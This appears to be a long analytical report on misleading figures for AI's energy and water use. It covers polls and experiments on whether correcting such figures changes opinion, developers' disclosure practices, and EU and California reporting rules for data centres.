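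Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could lower the probability a model gives the correct token from 80% to 40%. The model's perplexity on that token would double from 1.25 to 2.5, but the token could still be its first choice.

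Comparing AI with people is difficult too. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), researchers from Redwood Research and elsewhere found that even fairly small models beat people at this task. Those models were far behind people at most other intellectual work, so a lead in predicting text is weak evidence of how far AI exceeds human ability overall.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the improvement. California's law and New York's amended act, by contrast, count the computing used for reinforcement learning towards their 10^26 thresholds.

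## Do wrong figures distort priorities, and does correcting them help?

Wrong figures about AI's energy and water use have rarely decided a law or a court case, but they could still change what people worry about and where they put their effort. A figure distorts someone's priorities only if three things are true:

1. The person has a false belief about how large a harm is.
2. The priority they give the harm depends on that belief.
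3. They would have chosen differently if they had known the right size.

### A tenfold error in a budget of 100 hours

Suppose an environmental group divides 100 volunteer hours among problems in proportion to the harm it thinks each one does. Someone then persuades the group that AI does ten times as much harm as it does.

| Problem | True harm | Hours with correct figures | Perceived harm | Hours with the error |
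|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 50 | 50 | 50 | 26 |
| Transport | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| AI | 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 |

The error moves 43 hours from heating and transport to AI. If AI had caused only 1% of the harm instead of 10%, the same tenfold error would have moved about 8 hours. In that case, a group that works only on the largest problem would not have changed its plans, because heating would still have come first.

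An error can also change nothing because the decision never depended on the size of the figure. A household that objects to paying for a data centre's grid connection is complaining about fairness, and its complaint is equally valid whether a chatbot reply takes 0.3 Wh or 3 Wh. Residents of Cerrillos could reasonably oppose a data centre that might use as much water as all of them do, without believing that it would use a thousand times as much. A low figure published by a company will not reassure people who distrust that company. Undark reports that many developers feed that distrust by using nondisclosure agreements to hide even basic facts about a project.

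### What people believe about AI's size

Americans worry more about the environmental impact of AI than of some much larger polluters. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) surveyed 3,154 adults in September 2025 and found that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's impact, compared with 29% for meat production, 29% for cryptocurrency and 23% for air travel.

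Yet AI emits far less than meat production or air travel. The IEA's figures imply that all data centres emit about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a third of 1% of the world's greenhouse gases. Aviation emits about five times as much, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization attributes about 12% of global emissions to livestock. The mismatch between these figures and the poll is the best sign that many people overestimate AI's present impact, but it isn't proof, because the people polled may have been thinking of water, or of how fast AI is growing.

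Researchers have rarely asked people for a number. In spring 2025, Patkar, Rani and colleagues surveyed 77 people recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn, mostly academics, software developers and students (*From Perception to Action*, 2026). When asked how a ChatGPT query compares with a Google search, 37 said it uses five times the energy, 25 said ten times and 6 said twice. The researchers consider nearly ten times correct because they assume a search uses 0.04 Wh, far below the 0.3 Wh that Google published in 2009.

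The researchers report that 88.3% of the sample, or 68 people, misjudged chatbots' energy use. Exactly 68 people chose "two times", "five times" or "ten times", so the count seems to include the 25 who agreed with the researchers. By the researchers' standard, 47 people (61%) were wrong and 5 didn't know.

In a second question, respondents estimated how many prompts use as much energy as charging an iPhone 14. The researchers' answer is 30 to 40, which was not among the options. In this small and unusually technical group, 41 people chose 100 or more, which greatly underestimates the energy a prompt uses, and 17 chose 20, which overestimates it.

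Pollsters sometimes teach people a figure by asking about it. In May 2023, for *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water*, Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they knew that an average conversation takes about 16 ounces of water, roughly a bottle. Only 10% said yes, but the question presented the estimate as a fact to all 1,000.

### Does opposition to data centres depend on the figures?

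Most recent polls ask about data centres instead of chatbots. In January 2026, 39% of Americans told Pew Research Center that data centres are mostly bad for the environment, and 4% said mostly good. 38% thought they were bad for home energy costs. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, that share was 67% among people who had heard a lot about data centres and 42% among those who had heard a little. Coverage may turn people against data centres, or opponents may follow the news more closely.

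Water comes up often in these polls, but usually alongside other worries. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, found that 65% of 3,200 adults opposed a data centre in their area, and "water" was among the words opponents used most. In a poll of 2,202 voters that the advocacy group ARI commissioned in July 2026, the worries listed were almost equally common.

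| Possible effect of data centres | Voters concerned |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | 77% |
| Subsidies from taxpayers at unknown cost | 77% |
| Agreements negotiated without enough public input | 75% |
| Heavy water use | 74% |
| Industrial noise | 73% |

Most voters in ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) would probably still have other reasons for concern if better figures removed all their worries about water. People who cite water may also have something wider in mind than their own supply. In a University of Houston survey, water was the third most common reason for opposing a data centre within a mile of home, yet 66% of respondents were not worried about their own access to water.

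Some researchers think that people who oppose data centres are really objecting to AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (University of Virginia's National Security Institute, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when the proposal is for a data centre. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, found that opposition fell from 57% to 38% when the proposal came with AI safety rules, even though such rules save no water or electricity. However, the institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in this result.

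Attitudes to AI can't fully explain opposition to local data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that this opposition rose 12 points to 61% over four months of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly stayed at 39%. If people opposed data centres only because of their views on AI, both numbers should have moved.

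### What happened when researchers corrected political numbers

Political scientists have long studied whether giving people the right number changes their opinions. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), James Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 people in Illinois about welfare. Giving some of them correct facts first, such as welfare's share of the federal budget, made no difference to the policies they supported. In a second experiment, students estimated that share and said what it should be. Those who then immediately learned the true figure, about 1%, became more favourable to welfare spending.

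In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens also found that learning correct facts changed people's policy preferences. Americans who learned that crime had been falling for years were less keen to spend more on prisons. Those who learned that foreign aid takes less than 1% of the budget were less keen to cut it. People who already knew a lot about politics changed their views the most.

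Later experiments were less encouraging. Eric Lawrence and John Sides gave people correct figures on topics such as poverty, unemployment and the ethnic make-up of the population, but attitudes hardly changed (*The Consequences of Political Innumeracy*, 2014). *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by Daniel Hopkins, Sides and Jack Citrin, reports seven experiments run over 11 years. Correct information lowered people's estimates of how many immigrants there are but had little effect on their views on immigration. The researchers suggest that disliking immigration may lead people to guess a higher number, rather than the reverse.

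In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what people thought of him.

These results may differ because some of the numbers bear more directly on the choice than others. The size of the foreign aid budget matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to cut it. The number of immigrants doesn't settle whether a person wants fewer, and one false claim about crime is a small part of what voters think about a candidate. If this explanation is right, correcting the figure for a chatbot reply should affect people's use of chatbots more than their willingness to accept a data centre nearby.

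### Experiments on AI's energy and water use

The few experiments on AI mostly fit that pattern. In the largest, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI harms the environment, to read that it helps, or to read nothing. The negative text took its numbers from the de Vries commentary that popularised the figure of 3 Wh per query. Attributing the numbers to a scientist rather than a news article made almost no difference.

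| Effect of the negative text | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | −29.4 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 |

Belief and support for regulation were both measured on a scale from −100 to 100. Belief changed a lot, but support changed less than a fifth as much. Even that change in support is uncertain, because it was statistically significant in a test for an increase only and would have narrowly missed significance in the usual test for a change in either direction.

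The text contained errors in both directions. It said adding AI to every Google search would take 29.2 TWh a year, while the IEA now puts a simple AI answer to every web search in the world at less than 4 TWh. It also gave 85 to 134 TWh as a possible future level of electricity use for AI worldwide, but AI-focused data centres already used about 170 TWh in 2025. No group read corrected numbers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of bad news.

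Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, came closer to testing the figures themselves. They told 2,247 voters in December 2025 that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 GWh of electricity in one month. A third of the voters also learned that this much water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses. Another third learned that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or one new aluminium smelter. More than 60% of every group opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference. With about 750 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of less than about 5 points.

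The Rainey Center, a policy group, reached the opposite conclusion, saying that opposition to data centres collapses when voters hear the truth. After its pollsters told voters in February 2026 that data centres recycle water, 33% said they had become more supportive and 13% said less. In May the same message produced a net shift of 31 points. But asking people whether a message has changed their minds is a weak test without a control group, and this message is only partly true, since many data centres still evaporate most of the water they take in.

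Figures seem to matter more when people choose which AI model to use. In an experiment with 365 people, Klesel and Messer (2026) found that an energy label multiplied the odds of choosing the more efficient model by more than 12. If one in five people would choose that model without the label, about three in four would choose it with the label. People who chose the more efficient model were also less satisfied with the answers, which the researchers describe as a placebo effect.

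General warnings may have less effect than a label. In Oregon State University's *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use, environmental protection, research shows*, messages about AI's environmental effects increased users' trust but tended not to change how they intended to use AI. The university also says in this announcement that high-performance computing may use a fifth of the world's energy by 2030. That resembles the 2015 forecast that all devices, networks and data centres would use 21% of the world's electricity. The IEA's forecast for data centres comes to about 0.8% of the world's energy, so the university's figure is too high by a factor of about 25.

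Even a successful nudge can save very little energy. Patkar and colleagues gave 11 people a chatbot with an energy-saving mode for five days, and the participants used that mode for 56% of their prompts. The researchers estimate that this saved 145 Wh in total, about what a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in just over four minutes.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

A wrong figure does more damage if attention to one problem comes at the expense of others. Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI argue that these warnings draw attention away from AI's present risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

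Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. The table shows how those headlines affected people's ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
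|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the idea of distraction. It fell just short of significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not recur in the larger third study. People also rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely than catastrophe, regardless of which headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise found in message tests that immediate harms raise more concern than extinction does.

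The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as support for its view that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment adds some support, because reading about AI's energy use also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points.

However, participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, while news space and legislators' time are limited. Psychologists have had a similar dispute over the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people who worry more about one danger worry less about others. Matthew Sisco and colleagues tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). Attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but people who worried more about the virus also tended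 to worry more about the climate. A wrong figure about AI could therefore take up news coverage and campaigners' time without making people care less about other problems.

### What would settle the argument?

Masley thinks wrong figures waste environmental effort. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he writes that people who care about the climate are "getting distracted by a non-issue". In his interview with Bateman, he estimates that it takes 200 to 1,000 prompts, presumably a day, to raise a person's emissions and water use by 1%. He argues that trying to save a few prompts takes time and effort that could go into larger cuts.

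His view predicts that people who learn the right figure will stop rationing chatbots and do more about heating or travel. The experiments make it plausible that they would stop rationing, but nobody has tested whether they would then do more about heating or travel. Avoiding chatbots may also take no effort away from other measures. And few people may ration their use, since the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) reports that few Australians had considered how their own use contributes to those costs.

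Ren and Hao put more weight on secrecy and local harm than on any single figure. Hao corrected the thousandfold error about Chile but kept her chapter's main argument, and Ren says nobody can verify a per-query number while companies disclose so little. If they are right, correcting the bottle claim should hardly affect local opposition, which fits Clark and Halsey's result. Publishing a site's actual water use should matter more, reducing opposition where use is low and increasing it where use is high. Researchers could test this by comparing how opinion changes after disclosure in towns that have to publish the data with how it changes over the same period in similar towns that don't.

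The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* is more pessimistic, arguing that complaining about AI's water use shows which group a person belongs to, so facts won't change their mind. That also fits Clark and Halsey's result, but the essay offers little evidence about the motives it describes. Koomey's simpler explanation is that people are asking whether the service is worth the water. Someone who values burgers but not chatbots can eat a burger that took more than 400 gallons to produce and still object to AI using much less.

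Others defend striking numbers because they draw attention to a real problem. Silicon Canals says the bottle comparison makes the infrastructure behind "apparently weightless software" visible, but loses its value once people treat it as universal. If this defence is right, people who have seen the bottle figure should demand more disclosure than people who have seen an accurate one, both before and after a correction. Accurate numbers can also be striking, such as the 2.7 million gallons a day that Google reported for the data centre that used the most water.

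A single experiment could test much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the bottle claim, the claim followed by a correction, one data centre's real water use, or nothing. Each person would then divide real money among home insulation, a local water charity and a campaign for disclosure, and do so again a month later. If Masley is right, the correction should move money to insulation. If the defenders of striking numbers are right, donations to the disclosure campaign should stay high even after the correction.

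The closest study under way is *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, a trial that Abel and Kalra (2026) registered in March with 1,400 planned participants. One group reads about local effects such as water shortages, another reads about the energy that different AI tasks use, and a third is the control. The researchers will measure participants' attitudes and whether they use AI in a task during the experiment. They have not posted results, and their design doesn't include a correction.

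## What would make public figures about AI more accurate?

Journalists often can't replace a wrong figure about an AI model with a better one, because most developers publish no data on energy or emissions. More disclosure would fix some wrong figures, but fixing others would require better habits among the people who publish and repeat them.

### How much developers disclose

Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable AI models, released between 2010 and March 2025, by what their developers had published. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer published a figure for energy or emissions, and as indirect if it published enough for outsiders to estimate one, such as the computing used in training or the model itself.

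From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed any data directly, and 17% of the models came with indirect data. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% of new models in 2022, then fell as companies kept more about their commercial models secret. By early 2025, most new notable models again came with no data of either kind.

Even the 10% includes rough estimates, because the researchers also counted figures that developers had calculated from a chip's rated power. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta's reports on three generations of its Llama models assumed the chips ran at full power throughout training.

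Disclosure was no better among the most popular models. Of the 20 most used on OpenRouter in May 2025, only Llama 3.3 70B came with direct data, and three others came with indirect data. Llama handled 2% of the text and the other three handled 14%, which left 84% to models with no disclosure. The count excludes the per-query figures that Altman and Google published later that year.

Disclosure was only slightly better for training in 2026. Morrison and colleagues write that most developers still report nothing, while a growing number publish partial estimates, usually for the final run alone. They cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up 10 to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies. If so, a company that reports only the final run understates its research computing by a factor of about 4 to 10.

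### What each kind of data would settle

| What a company could publish | What it would help settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Median energy per prompt, with the method | Whether an ordinary question takes 3 Wh or 0.3 Wh | The electricity use of the whole service |
| Energy by type of task, with the number of requests | What 2.5 billion prompts a day add up to | Where the electricity and water come from |
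| Metered water and power at each site | Whether a permit's maximum resembles normal use | How much of it is due to one chatbot |
| Energy for a training run and the experiments before it | Whether "five cars" describes a typical model | The energy people use when they run the model |

Publishing the method behind a figure lets other people adjust it. Google's paper on Gemini lists what its figure of 0.24 Wh includes, so outsiders can add the water used at power stations or remove the credit for clean electricity. They can't do this with Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh because he gave no method. The main objections to Google's figure are that it is a median, covers only text and comes from the company that sells the product.

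Two members of Luccioni's team created the AI Energy Score, which runs many models through the same kinds of task and records the energy that the chips use for 1,000 queries. Among the text generators that Luccioni and colleagues list, the results range from 19 Wh for Google's small Gemma 7B to 3,426 Wh for Cohere's Command-R Plus, a 181-fold difference. Energy use also varies by task. T5 11b, for example, used six times as much energy to find answers in a text as to sort texts into categories.

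Such a test is useful for ranking models but a poor guide to how much energy a commercial service uses. Llama 3 70B scored 1.7 Wh per query, while the chips processing Google's median prompt used 0.14 Wh. The models and prompts differ, but part of the gap may come from commercial services answering many requests at once. The score also leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. A company that keeps its model secret can choose not to be listed, so people have to extrapolate from open models. EcoLogits did this when it estimated that writing a short email with GPT-4 takes more than 100 Wh.

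Energy figures for each type of task would be the most useful to customers. At the averages in Garland and Heneghan's model (0.26 Wh for general chat, 1.6 Wh for reasoning and 5.5 Wh for deep problem solving), an office whose requests are 95% chat and 5% reasoning would average 0.33 Wh per request. An office with 70% chat, 25% reasoning and 5% deep problem solving would average 0.86 Wh. If suppliers published a figure for each type, customers could calculate the average for their own mix. Both research teams suggest that organisations ask for energy data when they buy AI services.

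Morrison and colleagues provide an example of fuller reporting on training. They measured each chip's power more than once a second, multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for data-centre overheads, and published results for each stage of training. They still had to guess at the emissions from making the chips, because manufacturers don't disclose them.

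### What the European Union requires

The EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database every year. EUDCA, the industry's European trade association, lists 31 data points, including total energy consumption, water input and reused waste heat. The European Commission publishes the data only in aggregate. According to EUDCA, public access to data about a single site depends on how each member state has put the rules into national law.

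A public label would change that. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes grades from A to G for two ratios:

- power usage effectiveness = total energy ÷ energy used by the computing equipment
- water usage effectiveness = litres of water taken in ÷ kWh used by the computing equipment

The Commission proposed the scheme on 21 September 2026, as ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports. Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due in 2027.

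The grades could correct the impression that a per-prompt figure leaves. Google's figures of 0.26 ml of water and 0.24 Wh of electricity per prompt work out to about 1.1 litres per kWh. The July draft gives any site above 1 litre per kWh a G for water, the worst grade, so the rate behind "five drops" per prompt would get a G.

Definitions matter here as much as in news reports. An earlier draft counted only drinking water, so a site cooled with river water could have earned an A. The July draft counts all fresh water.

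But residents can't tell from the grades how much water a site takes. A 100-megawatt site at 0.1 litres per kWh would take in 88 million litres a year and get an A, while a 1-megawatt site at 1.1 litres per kWh would take in about 10 million litres and get a G. The figures also come from the operators themselves, and the Commission is to consider auditing some of them only when it reviews the scheme in 2028.

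The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in technical documents. They must give these documents to regulators on request but don't have to publish them.

### What California requires

On the day the Commission proposed its label, Governor Newsom signed seven bills on data centres, three of which require disclosure of water or other resource use. He had vetoed a similar water bill a year earlier. *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that lawmakers and environmental groups credited public anger at data centres for this year's legislation.

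State Assembly member Diane Papan wrote the two bills on water. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026), anyone seeking a first business licence or permit for a data centre must estimate its water use for the busiest day, the busiest month and an average year. At each renewal, the operator must report the previous year's actual use, and a knowingly false report is perjury.

Masley and Hao lacked these numbers when they argued about Google's plans in Chile. Several years of Californian reports would show how far actual use usually falls below the estimates.

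Papan's other law, described in GovBuddy's *AB 2469* (2026), stops cities and counties from approving a new data centre, or an expansion that raises peak water use, until the developer provides a water supply assessment and the projected water use. The developer must also pay for any new pipes, treatment or storage the site needs.

The April version of AB 2619, described in the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *AB 2619 (Papan)* (2026), also required operators to report the water used to generate their electricity. The final law dropped this requirement. It still requires operators to report both "total" and "direct" water use but defines only "direct" use, so they may calculate the total in different ways.

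Estimates of AI's water use that leave out power stations can miss nearly all of the water. Morrison and colleagues put cooling water for the Olmo 3 models at zero, because the main data centre has a sealed cooling loop, but they estimate that generating the electricity took about 15.8 million litres.

Some places, including San Diego County, don't issue business licences, so operators there may have no licence to renew and no yearly report to file. Neither law requires anyone to publish the reports. Michael Kiparsky, a water researcher at Berkeley, calls the bills "necessary, but not sufficient" in LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* (2026). He wants the state to post the data in one place and send experts to help small towns interpret them. Legislators had removed a requirement for state guidance, which would have cost about $2 million in the first year and $1 million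 a year after that.

### Why the industry resists

Trade groups told the Assembly committee that competitors could deduce trade secrets from a site's water and energy use. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies compete fiercely and still list their ingredients.

The secrecy argument is stronger for more detailed figures. A competitor could learn very little from the yearly water total for a building with hundreds of tenants. It could learn more from the energy per query of a named model, because it could run Epoch AI's calculation in reverse. Epoch AI got 0.3 Wh by assuming 100 billion active parameters. If OpenAI published 0.6 Wh for an answer of the same length, a rival could infer about 200 billion, though it would have to guess how busy the chips were. Averages by type of task, taken across several models, would reveal less.

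The groups also warned of espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, but the committee's summary of their case doesn't explain how a yearly water total would help an attacker.

Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition objects that the bills single out one industry. She told CalMatters that other large commercial and industrial users should report too, to put the numbers in context. This is a reasonable argument for requiring more industries to report, but not for exempting data centres. AB 2619 states that California has long required businesses to report water withdrawals that may affect supplies.

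Both sides of the debate over the bill used figures with the usual faults. Opponents said data centres used about 39 billion gallons of water in 2025, far less than the food and drink industry's 533 billion. The 39 billion figure is more than twice the 17 billion gallons of direct use reported for 2023, and it isn't clear from the committee's summary what the newer figure covers. Opponents also said 83% of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building, which leaves out the 17% that worry residents most.

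The committee's analysis repeated a 2022 NPR article's claim that a mid-sized data centre uses 300,000 gallons a day. At that rate, about 155 sites would account for all 17 billion gallons. The United States has thousands of data centres, so most must use far less.

### How to publish, repeat and retire a figure

Better data won't help if people drop the conditions attached to them. Conditions are safest in the same sentence as the number, because people copy sentences and tables without the surrounding text. The five-cars estimate, for example, spread through a tweet of a table headed "Training one model".

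| As people repeat it | With the missing details |
|---|---|
| A chatbot reply uses a bottle of water | By 2025–26 estimates, a chatbot reply uses about 1 to 15 ml of water, including water used by power stations |
| DeepSeek built its model for $5.6 million | The computing for V3's final training run would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, without research or staff |
| An AI prompt uses 0.24 Wh | In May 2025 the median text prompt to Google's Gemini used 0.24 Wh, by Google's own measurement and without training |

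The longer versions are harder to fit in a headline, but they let a reader tell when a figure is out of date or describes something else. Caveats don't make up for a lack of evidence, however. As many as 64 of the 76 papers that repeated the lichen figure presented it as an estimate, but no evidence supported it.

Corrections can work on the people who see them, as Nyhan and colleagues found in fact-checking experiments, but reaching people is harder. Google's researchers corrected the five-cars estimate in 2021, but Luccioni and colleagues still found it in some of the news articles they examined four years later.

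A correction should appear on the page where people find the old number and give both figures, the date and the reason for the change. Hao publicly explained the unit error in her book and printed the new wording. Ren's statement that his 519 ml figure doesn't describe current systems should appear with the 2024 *Washington Post* article, where a writer looking for the number would see it.

Authors can also retire their own estimates, as Strubell did in the 2025 paper she co-wrote. The paper says that "five cars" doesn't represent AI training in general, and that training large language models now typically emits more. The second point matters because a reader who learned only that the old figure was too high might conclude that training emits little.

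Repeating Luccioni and colleagues' count of 100 news articles would be an easy way to test whether disclosure and corrections change what journalists write. If about half of the articles still gave 3 Wh or "ten times a web search", the lower figures from Google, Altman and Epoch AI would have made little difference to the coverage. Counting how many articles give a date and a source for their number would also show whether reporting habits had improved.
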